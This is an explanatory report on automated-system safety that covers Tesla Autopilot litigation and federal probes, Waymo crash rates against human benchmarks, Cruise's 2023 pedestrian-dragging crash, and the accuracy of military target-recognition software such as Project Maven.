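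Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to set the verdict aside. She refused in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), an advocacy group, filed a brief supporting Tesla in July. In September the plaintiffs replied that the jury had heard enough evidence both of defects and of a misled driver (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November Tesla was still asking the court to throw out the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness alone had caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

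The Key Largo case was civil, so the jury could assign each party a percentage of the responsibility. Arizona prosecutors didn't have that option, because a criminal court has to decide whether a particular defendant committed a crime. The different outcomes at Tempe and Key Largo therefore don't show that Tesla behaved worse than Uber.

### Why people stop watching

Vasquez had driven the Tempe route 73 times in autonomous mode. By the rule of three, 73 laps without a crash are compatible with a crash rate of up to 4% per lap, which would be extremely high. Yet to the driver, they would feel like strong evidence that the car was safe. Looking at a phone is dangerous only if the machine fails during the glance. A good machine rarely does, so almost every glance ends without harm and the driver comes to believe that glancing is safe.

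The NTSB calls this *automation complacency*, meaning inadequate monitoring of an automated system, usually because it seldom fails. Operators detect a smaller share of a system's failures when failures are rare, which fits Bainbridge's argument about highly reliable systems.

Complacency only partly explains Vasquez's conduct. Her phone began streaming the show at 9:16 p.m., a few minutes before the car reached a public road. She had therefore decided to have it on before that trip could make her complacent, although the earlier laps may have persuaded her that this was safe.

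In a 1993 experiment that the NTSB cites, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh measured complacency in 24 people using a simplified flight simulator. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system looked for engine faults, and they had to catch any faults it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group detected roughly a third of the faults the system missed, compared with about four-fifths in the other group.

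Another 16 people had only the engine gauges to watch, and they caught the misses very well whether or not the automation's reliability varied. This qualifies the NTSB's statement that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation. People may do it well if they have nothing else to do and the session is short. Both conditions are unrealistic for a car, and the automation in the simulator also failed far more often than a usable car would. But the result supports the NTSB's criticism of Uber for giving one person two jobs.

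Drivers can also crash while looking straight at the danger. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues had 106 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track. After about half an hour, the car in front changed lanes to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag in the way, and the automated car did not respond. Of the 76 drivers in the relevant trials, 21 (28%) crashed with their eyes on the object, many apparently expecting the car to deal with it. Explaining the system's limits beforehand did not prevent these crashes.

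### What driver monitoring can do

That experiment also tested reminders to supervise the car, which kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. But monitoring software can measure only where drivers look and what their hands are doing, not whether they understand that they must act.

After the Tempe crash, Uber installed a camera system that alerts an operator who has looked away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. The NTSB approved, but the alert alone would have done little to help Vasquez during her last glance away, which began six seconds before the impact. An alert after three seconds would have left her about three. By the NTSB's figures, an operator had to brake fully about two seconds before the impact to stop in time, so she would have had about one second to look up, understand the scene and brake.

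The report to the supervisor could have been more valuable. The operator's 26.5-second glance would have triggered a report more than 20 minutes before the crash, and similar behaviour on earlier shifts might have led to a warning or dismissal. A private owner such as McGee has no supervisor, so the car itself would have to impose a consequence, such as slowing down or preventing the driver from engaging Autopilot again.

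The NTSB has been asking for better driver monitoring since 2017, after a fatal Tesla crash in Williston, Florida. It recommended that six manufacturers develop ways to sense more effectively whether drivers are engaged, and to alert them when they are not. By the time of the Tempe report, most had replied with plans or descriptions of current work.

### Federal investigations of Tesla's supervised system

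Tesla now sells a more capable system called Full Self-Driving (FSD), which also handles junctions and turns. Despite its name, FSD is a *Level 2* system on the industry's scale of automation, so the driver must supervise it constantly. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, has been investigating two main questions about it.

In October 2024 NHTSA began to examine how FSD performs in sun glare, fog and airborne dust, after four crashes, including one in which a Tesla killed a pedestrian. FSD relies entirely on cameras, and has software to detect poor visibility and warn the driver. Larwood and colleagues recommend this kind of warning when a system reaches the limits of the conditions it can handle. According to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, NHTSA found evidence that the software can fail to detect poor visibility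 or warn the driver too late.

NHTSA raised the inquiry to an *engineering analysis* in March 2026. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* explains that the agency takes this step when it has found enough evidence that a safety problem may be real and significant. An engineering analysis is often the last step before a recall, but it does not establish a defect. This one covers 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. Tesla had updated the detection software after the pedestrian's death, but the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes.

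These crashes are worse for the operator than Tempe was in one respect. If the detector fails along with the cameras, the lack of a warning wrongly suggests that the cameras are working. The driver can see the fog or glare but cannot tell how much of it the software can handle.

NHTSA opened the other inquiry, into traffic violations, in October 2025, after collecting dozens of reports of Teslas running red lights or driving on the wrong side of the road under FSD. By December it was looking at 62 complaints, and the investigation covered 2.9 million vehicles. Ott's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* reports that many drivers in the accidents said the car had given no warning before behaving erratically. Tesla says it has repeatedly told drivers to be ready to intervene at all times. NHTSA gave the company until 23 February 2026 to answer its questions.

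On 18 November 2026, Hill and Parkinson described three more fatal crashes in the US in which Autopilot or FSD was reported as engaged (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, 2026). Such a report does not establish that the system caused the crash, and the federal records are partly redacted. The count may also be incomplete, because NHTSA believed during its poor-visibility inquiry that limitations in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting. Without both a full count of crashes and the distance driven with each system in each condition, nobody outside Tesla can calculate how often supervised driving fails in fog.

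## Driverless taxis: crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, publishes the distance its cars have driven themselves in each city, which Tesla does not. NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of automated cars since 2021, so outsiders can calculate Waymo's crash rate per mile. Waymo's taxis are *Level 4*, meaning they need no human supervision within set limits of place and weather. Their crash record therefore mainly reflects errors by the automated system and other road users, although remote staff sometimes help the cars.

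### Building a human benchmark

A fair comparison requires an estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed over the same miles. To make this estimate, Waymo starts with police crash records and state mileage estimates for the counties where its taxis run. It leaves out freeways because its taxis have driven few miles on them.

One of the researchers' three adjustments is to weight the human crash rate towards the districts where Waymo drives most, since dense areas have more crashes. The resulting human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a national average would not be a useful comparison.

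The researchers also count crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because a collision between two human drivers involves two human-driven cars, whereas a collision between a Waymo and a human driver involves only one Waymo. The average American crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing human crashes by human miles would make Waymo's crash rate relative to human drivers look almost twice as high as it is.

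The last adjustment is for crashes that nobody reported to the police. A federal estimate puts these at 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo divides the police figure by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Waymo does not make this correction for crashes that set off an airbag or cause serious injury.

### Crashes per mile

Waymo researchers published the company's main peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). Over 56.7 million miles, Waymo's cars had 79% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, with the largest reduction at intersections.

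The latest update, from September 2026, covers 271.3 million miles to the end of June. Waymo's cars had about 182 injury crashes, 82% fewer than the 1,023 expected from the benchmark. They had three crashes with a serious injury or a death, 95% fewer than the expected 58. All these counts include crashes that other people caused.

Both reductions are too large to be due to chance. If crashes are independent, their number follows a *Poisson distribution*, the standard model for counts of rare events. Under this model, the 95% interval for 182 observed crashes is 157 to 210, which corresponds to a reduction of 79% to 85%. For three crashes, the interval is 0.6 to 8.8, or a reduction of 85% to 99%. These intervals don't account for uncertainty in the benchmark.

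The correction for unreported crashes affects the result more than chance does. Without it, the benchmark would be about 696 injury crashes, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo's announcement described the 841 fewer injury crashes as "at least 841 people" spared an injury. "At least" is too strong, because without the correction there would be only 514 fewer crashes. But the finding of fewer crashes does not depend on the correction, since airbag crashes fell by 82% without it.

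| Type of injury crash | Benchmark | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Following an earlier crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

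Almost half of Waymo's crashes are front-to-rear. A car has much less control over being hit from behind than over hitting the car ahead. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found serious mistakes by other drivers in many of them.

### An insurers' check, and the objections

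The best independent test comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund entirely (Teoh, 2019, *Driving Automation Research Program*). In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) dealt with unreported crashes by removing minor crashes from the driverless count, instead of adding estimated crashes to the human count. They read the written account of every Level 4 crash reported from July 2021 to December 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it. Two of the three had to agree, and all three discussed the rest. They judged 22% of 736 crashes to be reportable or possibly reportable.

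Waymo's driverless cars had 64 reportable crashes over about 50 million miles. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, so Waymo's rate is 68% lower. Allowing for chance with the Poisson method, the reduction ranges from about 60% to 76%. The researchers' judgment of which crashes were reportable adds more uncertainty than chance does, but they would have had to wrongly exclude about 139 reportable crashes for the two rates to be equal.

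IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports an 81% reduction in injury crashes, close to the 79% that Kusano and colleagues found over a similar period. Both studies are weakened by their reliance on Waymo's own mileage figures and on crash reports that the companies wrote.

The results varied by city. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had only just begun operating. IIHS compared Waymo with human drivers across each whole urban area, without weighting for the districts where Waymo drove. If the taxis worked mostly in the busiest parts of San Francisco, this method would understate their advantage there.

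*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the mileage problem by comparing only the mix of crash types. It covers every company that files reports, and finds that intersection and single-vehicle crashes make up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. This agrees with Waymo's pattern, but the comparison doesn't measure how often either group crashes.

Some analysts object that Waymo's cars have an easier job because they drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that freeways, which the IIHS study left out, account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. The benchmark leaves out freeways too, so the comparison is fair for city streets but cannot be extended to freeways. It also cannot be extended to driving in snow, because none of the five cities in the data gets much snow.

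The Inquirer also points out that a driverless taxi often travels empty, so fewer people are on board to be injured in a crash. That must lower the injury rate somewhat. But Waymo counts injuries to anyone involved, and airbags go off whether or not a car is empty, so empty seats cannot explain most of the difference.

It is harder to decide which human drivers to compare Waymo with. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, and people in old cars without modern safety equipment. It is the right benchmark for estimating how a city's crashes would change if Waymo replaced average drivers, but a sober person with a new car may want to know whether the taxi is safer than they are. In an insurance study with the reinsurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. The age of the car therefore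 explains little of the difference. Waymo says it cannot build a benchmark of sober drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive.

This evidence applies only to Waymo, and other companies do not publish their driverless mileage as Waymo does. An early San Francisco study, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), found that the General Motors subsidiary Cruise crashed more often per driverless mile than Waymo, but it covered only about a million miles for Waymo and three-quarters of a million for Cruise.

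### Do the miles settle the question of deaths?

RAND's requirement of 275 million miles without a death comes from Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), written when no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. The figure is based on the 2013 American death rate. At the 2024 rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, the requirement falls to 250 million.

Waymo was driving more than 4 million miles a week by June 2026, so it must have passed 275 million miles in early July. But the calculation applies only if there have been no deaths. On 19 January 2025 a Tesla travelling at about 95 mph hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo at a red light, and a 27-year-old man died. Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks such incidents, calls it the first fatal collision involving a driverless car. No driver in the Waymo's position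 could have prevented the crash. But the human death rate also includes crashes that one of the drivers could not have prevented, so leaving this one out would bias the comparison in Waymo's favour.

With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles, which Waymo would reach in spring 2027 at its June pace. With two deaths it rises to 578 million miles, and with three to 711 million. Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes, but any would be among its three crashes with serious injury or death, unless a police report was missing. One death in 271 million miles would be about a third of the 2013 human rate, and three would be almost exactly equal to it.

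The national death rate is also a crude benchmark, because it includes motorways and country roads and counts the people killed rather than the vehicles involved. Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, though its low rate of serious injury makes a low death rate likely.

A very safe fleet can also fail Kalra and Paddock's test. Cars with a fifth of the human death rate would have only a 55% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. So the January 2025 crash is weak evidence against Waymo, even though its record now includes a death.

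Totals for a single city are even weaker evidence. In Atlanta, Waymo has had no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles, compared with about 1.9 expected at the human benchmark rate. Average human drivers would have a 15% chance of also having none over that distance.

### Stopped school buses and dark traffic lights

Crash rates leave out dangerous driving that hurts nobody. American drivers must stop when a school bus extends its stop sign, because children may cross the road. In September 2025 a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around a stopped bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. In Austin, the school district documented more than 20 violations by Waymo vehicles. None of these incidents injured a child, so Waymo's injury figures exclude them.

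Waymo changed its software in November 2025 and filed a recall in December covering just over 3,000 cars. A recall of this kind is mostly paperwork for an update the cars have already received. But Austin recorded at least five more violations after the update, and the NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026.

An Austin school police official complained that 98% of drivers ticketed for illegally passing a school bus never get a second ticket, whereas Waymo's cars kept doing it. The comparison is partly unfair because it treats a fleet that meets buses all day as one motorist, but he was right about how the two learn. A ticket corrects only the driver who gets it. Waymo's engineers can correct every car at once, but every car keeps the fault until they find the right correction.

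In an earlier case, a software update apparently worked. In December 2023, a Waymo in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards at an odd angle. A few minutes later, a second Waymo hit the same pickup. The software had mispredicted the pickup's path because of the way the pickup was facing. Two human drivers could also have made this mistake, but one driver's error would not have made the other's much more likely. Waymo updated the whole fleet by mid-January 2024 and then recalled the earlier software, which had run on 444 cars.

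The Poisson intervals assume that crashes are independent, but the cars share software, and crashes from a common fault come in clusters. The true uncertainty is therefore larger than the intervals show. Waymo's total also combines miles from many software versions. The company says, correctly, that splitting the miles by version would leave too little data on each. But a new version can bring a new fault to every car on the same day, and miles driven on earlier versions are only indirect evidence of how safe the new one is.

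The cars can also fail together when one event affects them all. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests came in at once that the staff fell behind, and cars waiting in the road added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended the service that evening.

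In February 2026 Waymo told Senator Edward Markey that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at a time for some 3,000 cars. If each answer takes a minute, they can handle 4,200 questions an hour, or 1.4 per car. That is plenty when questions come at random. But if a thousand cars each met a dark signal every five minutes and asked every time, they would send 12,000 questions an hour. Waymo had set the confirmation rule when outages were small and its fleet was smaller. It later gave the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross intersections with fewer questions. The cars had difficulty only when hundreds of signals were dark at once, which testing one intersection at a time could not have revealed.

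In the most serious pedestrian case of early 2026, the software may have done better than a human driver would have. On 23 January, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to Semafor's *Waymo strikes child in first reported human accident* (2026), the company said the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. That cut the energy of the impact, which grows with the square of the speed, by about seven-eighths. Using its own model, Waymo estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

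These numbers come from Waymo and cover only the time after the child appeared. A careful driver might already have been going slower than 17 mph beside a school at drop-off time. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reported that NHTSA and the NTSB had begun investigations.

### Mistakes by remote staff

When a Waymo car cannot interpret a scene, it sends a question to a remote assistant. The assistant does not steer, and the car treats the answer as one input among others in its decision. Waymo says outside auditors have confirmed that this counts as autonomous driving. But a wrong answer can lead a car that was right to hesitate to commit a traffic violation.

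According to the NTSB's preliminary account, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus on 12 January 2026 and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus. Two years earlier, a Waymo in San Francisco entered an intersection on a red light after a remote worker gave it a wrong instruction. A moped rider braked and fell, though the car did not touch him.

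In both cases the person was on duty and paying attention, unlike the operator at Tempe. Each had to judge a scene remotely, through cameras, in a few seconds, and was consulted only because the software had difficulty with it. No public figures show how often remote staff answer wrongly or how often they prevent an error. Crashes that follow a wrong answer count towards Waymo's rates, so the 82% reduction reflects the performance of the cars and staff together.

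### Cruise, 2023: a car that dragged a pedestrian

Cruise ran driverless taxis in San Francisco alongside Waymo. On the night of 2 October 2023, one of its cars and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman was crossing against the signal. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which braked hard but hit her and stopped on top of her. The Nissan's driver fled.

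The Cruise car then started moving again. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and it was programmed to leave the traffic lane after a minor collision of that kind. The car pulled towards the kerb at up to about 7 mph and dragged the woman about 20 feet. The engineering firm Exponent, which examined the crash for Cruise, found that a camera had shown her legs throughout, but the software did not track them as part of a pedestrian.

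Human error caused the first impact, and the second may have been unavoidable, but the dragging was solely the automated system's error. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) says that a human driver would probably have stayed stopped, and Exponent thought the same of an attentive driver. People know that someone who has just disappeared in front of the bonnet must still be nearby, but the software did not retain that inference. The rule to pull over was reasonable, since doing so is good practice after a minor collision such as a scraped door. The design error was letting the car move before it had located the pedestrian.

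Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars in November 2023 and updated the software so that they would remain stationary after such a collision. In the recall filing, it estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had travelled about 5 million miles without a driver, so road testing had little chance of exposing the fault. Even if none of these crashes had occurred over that distance, the company could only have ruled out a rate higher than about one in 1.7 million miles.

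Cruise's account of the crash did the company at least as much harm as the crash itself. Cruise described the first impact to journalists and showed some of them a video that ended before the dragging. The next day its staff met regulators, including NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles, and played a longer video without mentioning the dragging. In some meetings a poor internet connection made the video freeze or skip. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise later hired, found that over 100 employees had known about the dragging before those meetings. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators rather than a plan to deceive.

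Cruise's first reports to NHTSA didn't mention that its car had dragged the injured woman. In November 2024, the company admitted to prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. It had already accepted a $1.5 million penalty from NHTSA and a $112,500 fine from California's utilities commission. Bloomberg reported that Cruise's settlement with the woman was roughly $10 million.

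California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, citing safety and misrepresentation, and two days later Cruise stopped driverless service everywhere. The update fixed the fault across the fleet within weeks, but Cruise never again carried paying passengers in a driverless car. General Motors ended the taxi business in December 2024, citing the cost of expansion and growing competition, but by then Cruise had lost more than a year in its competition with Waymo.

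## Image recognition that failed to find military targets in new conditions

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental program that recognises targets in images (*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Defense One). The program did well when one sensor viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle. When it had to find several missiles in data from a second sensor, which looked almost straight down, it was right about 25% of the time, with a confidence of 90%. Simpson attributed the failure to the training data rather than the algorithm.

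The angle, the sensor and the number of missiles all changed, so the result does not show which change caused the failure. The report also does not include the number of images or a definition of a right answer. Still, chance in a small sample is unlikely to explain the failure. Even if there were only 20 images, with five right answers, the 95% confidence interval would run from 9% to 49%, well below 90%.

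### How a model can be confident and wrong

An image classifier converts pixels into *features*, numerical measurements of properties such as edges, outlines and textures. It combines these into a score for each class of object it has learned. During training, software adjusts the features and their weights until the right class usually gets the highest score on labelled examples. The classifier can therefore rely on any feature that separates the classes in those examples, even one unrelated to what makes an object a missile.

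If every training image of a missile launcher shows it from the side, a classifier can learn to distinguish launchers from ordinary trucks and buildings by the long tube above a row of wheels. From overhead, the wheels are hidden and the tube is a pale strip, much like the roof of a truck. Several launchers parked together form an outline that appears in none of the training images, and a different sensor changes the brightness and texture. A person who knows what a launcher is can work out how it must look from above, but the classifier has learned only which patterns went with which label, so it keeps using the same features when they no longer help identify launchers. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot whom Defense One cites, attributes brittleness to this kind of imbalance, in which the training data has too many images from one vantage point and too few from other angles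 and distances.

The confidence figure comes from a separate step. Most classifiers turn their scores into probabilities with the *softmax* formula. If *z*₁ to *z*ₖ are the scores for *k* classes, the probability given to class *i* is:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / [exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + … + exp(*z*ₖ)]

The table applies it to three images, with invented scores.

| Image | Launcher score | Truck score | Building score | Confidence in "launcher" |
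|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar side view | 4 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 90% |
| Unfamiliar view, weak match to every class | 1 | −1.5 | −2.5 | 90% |
| Unfamiliar view, misleading features very strong | 8 | 3 | 1 | 99% |

In the second row, every score is three points lower, so the image matches all three classes less well. The confidence stays at 90% because the formula depends only on the differences between the scores. In the third row, the scores are double those of the familiar view, and the confidence rises to 99% even though the training data contained no such scene. The probabilities must also add up to 100%, so if the image shows a tractor and the model has no class for tractors, the formula still divides the full 100% among launcher, truck and building.

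Softmax confidence measures how much better an image fits one learned class than the others, but not whether the training data covered that kind of scene.

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right in 90% of the cases to which it assigns 90% confidence. The Air Force program's confidence was 65 percentage points higher than its accuracy. An operator who trusted its 90% figure would have expected ten wrong answers in a hundred and got 75. The high figure would also have given the operator less reason to check the answers.

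Engineers often correct overconfidence by dividing all the scores by a constant before applying softmax. Dividing the first row's scores by two, for example, lowers the confidence from 90% to 68%. They choose the constant by comparing confidence with accuracy on images whose contents they know. If all those images show the familiar view, the constant will suit only that view. The division also doesn't change which class scores highest, so the Air Force program would still have been right only 25% of the time.

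### Maven's recognition accuracy

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to use image recognition to find objects in drone video, because its drones were filming far more than its analysts could watch. Maven has since grown into a planning tool that combines many kinds of intelligence.

Project Maven's first models did badly in Somalia, according to an interview with Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a history of the project (Hendrix, 2026, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*). The software assessed each video frame separately and detected an object in some frames but not others, so its markings flickered on and off. It also marked far too many things, and the analysts soon stopped using it. They returned to it after a specialist helped them adjust it, and it eventually spotted a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen.

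Several accuracy figures for Maven have since become public. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* covers the first combat trials, in the Middle East. Manson gave figures for the Philippines and Ukraine to The Wire China, and a review of her book, *Point, click, destroy*, adds one for Afghanistan. Air Force Times repeats Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024.

| Conditions | Maven's accuracy | Source |
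|---|---|---|
| Middle East, one week into combat trials | about 80% | Trajectory Magazine |
| Afghanistan | 70% | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Philippines | 30% or lower | The Wire China |
| Ukraine, before retraining | 10% to 30% | The Wire China |
| Overall, published in 2024 | about 60%, against 84% for human analysts | Air Force Times |
| Bad weather or poor visibility, published in 2024 | below 30% | Air Force Times |

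The drop in the Philippines is a clear case of distribution shift. In Afghanistan people had walked across dusty yellow ground, but in the Philippines they walked in front of green jungle. Manson says the objects were also different, so the background may not explain the whole drop. In Ukraine the models could not recognise objects in snow or identify Russian tanks, because their makers had trained them on images of other places and other equipment.

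These figures do not form a trend, because they come from different models, tasks and years. "Accuracy" may also mean different things. Suppose a landscape contains 100 tanks and a model marks 80 objects, of which 60 are tanks. The model has found 60% of the tanks, and 75% of its marks are correct. A commander checking whether any tanks remain needs the first figure, while one about to fire at a marked object needs the second.

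The comparison with people also needs care. Manson says Maven's team struggled for a long time to measure accuracy because it had no baseline for human analysts. The 84% figure later provided one, but it probably describes analysts looking at the same images as the software. In practice, much of the video would go unwatched without the software, so a model that finds 60% of the objects in it is better than having no one watch it.

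How much a model helps also depends on how people use it. If the published figures are shares of targets found, and an analyst checks only objects the model has marked, together they would find about 50% of the targets (0.60 × 0.84), fewer than the analyst would find alone. If both searched every image and their misses were independent, they would find about 94%. That estimate is optimistic, because fog or camouflage would often make both miss the same target.

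### No newer figure

No newer overall accuracy figure for Maven appears to be public. In May 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which runs Maven's image recognition, said that Maven had 20,000 active users and that the delay before its models produced a result had fallen by 80% in a year (*VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, 2025). He called the speed of reaching a conclusion the best measure of what kind of year the agency was having, but speed does not show whether the conclusions are correct.

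Whitworth was more cautious in an interview for Defense One's *AI is helping the Pentagon go from finding targets to predicting threats* (2025). He said distinguishing enemies from others took several layers of evidence, and that his agency always looked for corroboration before claiming a positive identification.

The NGA has also begun to accredit models. It had approved two by May 2025, including one used in Maven, and *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* describes a 90-day process in 2026 for companies that want their models accredited. Accreditation shows that a model has met a standard, but not how often it errs in snow. Outsiders have few ways to find out, since Maven has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years and its budget is classified, according to Lawfare.

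The 60% figure therefore describes earlier models. Developers have since retrained them, and the current ones may be much better. Manson's reporting suggests that the improvement is uneven. In 2023 Maven's team began a large effort to photograph Chinese ships, and it later showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a model that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy was still lower than anyone would want, and that a drop of sea spray on a boat's only camera could make the software lose track of a ship.

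*Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), by the American think tank SCSP, is much more favourable. It considers the technology mature and blames the intelligence agencies for still relying mainly on people. But the two uses it calls proven are detecting changes from a known baseline and monitoring objects over time. In both, software can compare new images with earlier ones of the same place or object, which is easier than recognising a new weapon in new terrain. SCSP could therefore be right about those uses without contradicting Manson.

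### Why military images are scarce

Training a single model may take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*. Even that many leaves few images for each condition the model might face. Suppose a developer wants to cover one type of launcher from eight directions and four heights, in five kinds of weather, with three kinds of camouflage and through four kinds of sensor. That makes 1,920 combinations, with about five images for each. With ten types of launcher, there would be about one image for every two combinations.

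An hour of video at 30 frames a second contains 108,000 images, but they may all show the same truck from the same side. A developer who counts such near-identical images as separate examples will overestimate the variety of the training data and the strength of any test that uses them.

Most of the images armed forces have come from a few places and viewpoints. American drones filmed the Middle East because the United States was fighting there, and they filmed mostly from above. Other armies rarely show their newest weapons and keep many of them under cover. Some equipment also looks different in war because crews add armour or nets, and images of these changes become available only after the fighting has begun.

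Older images may be unusable. Maven's team had several years of drone video, but it was stored in cupboards and did not work with the current systems. Labelling was also difficult because the first labellers, volunteers from the armed services, were inconsistent, and some got so fed up that they wrote expletives on the images. The NGA now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone. Secrecy makes labelling harder because developers cannot send classified images to just anyone with a computer.

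*Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a Naval Postgraduate School report by Kroll and Berzins (2022), argues that a finite set of data can never cover everything a real environment could produce, so performance in use is necessarily lower than in tests. "Necessarily" is slightly too strong, since a test can be harder than real use. But the warning applies fully when testers draw their images from the same collection as the training data, as they usually do.

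### Camouflage, decoys and deliberate attacks

An enemy also deliberately changes what the camera sees. Camouflage hides the features the model uses to detect a target, so the model misses it. A decoy has those features, so the model marks a worthless object as a target. The decoy only has to copy what the sensor records. A painted wooden shape of the right size may be enough for an overhead camera, but a decoy meant for a heat sensor would also need to give off heat like a warm engine.

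Wrecked tanks can also act as unintended decoys. In Ukraine, according to Manson, Maven's models could not distinguish working tanks from tanks whose turrets had been blown off, so officers could not use the models to check whether an attack had succeeded. An army that relied on such a model might fire more missiles at wrecks.

Other attacks target learned models specifically. In an advocacy paper, ARI describes an experiment in which researchers put pieces of tape on a stop sign and a model classified it with high confidence as a speed limit sign. ARI also warns of *data poisoning*, in which an enemy tampers with the training images so that the model learns a fault.

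A model's average error rate is much less informative when an enemy can influence the conditions. Suppose a model fails in 2% of the conditions its developers can think of. If conditions varied at random, it would fail about 2% of the time, but an enemy who discovered which conditions make it fail could try to create them every time.

ARI concludes that people must stay in or on the loop because they can recognise attacks that algorithms cannot. This is true of the tape, which does not fool drivers, but it is less convincing for decoys and camouflage, which armies developed to fool people. For these, adding a second sensor may help more than having a person check the same image.

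### Retraining and new images

The simplest remedy is to collect images from the new conditions and retrain the model on them. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Americans gathered more satellite images, including pictures of the tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Manson says the Americans asked companies such as Microsoft and Amazon to retrain the models overnight. Detection scores then began to recover from their low of 10% to 30%. But she told The Wire China that the recovery took time, a delay that matters most in the opening days of a war.

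The NGA has since tried to shorten the delay. Whitworth described a system called GAMBLER, which he said lets troops build a model in the field in hours or days instead of months, using data from their own drones and sensors. This could be very useful when an army moves from desert to forest. But a model built quickly from a few local images also works only in a narrow range of conditions, and troops under fire may not have time to set aside images to test it properly. GAMBLER also cannot help troops recognize a weapon that nobody has photographed.

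Some failures call for different hardware. Training on more images of ships might help a model recognize them through a little spray, but no training can help when a drop of water on the lens hides a ship completely. Manson points out that a drone boat with several lenses would be less vulnerable.

### Simulated images and pretrained models

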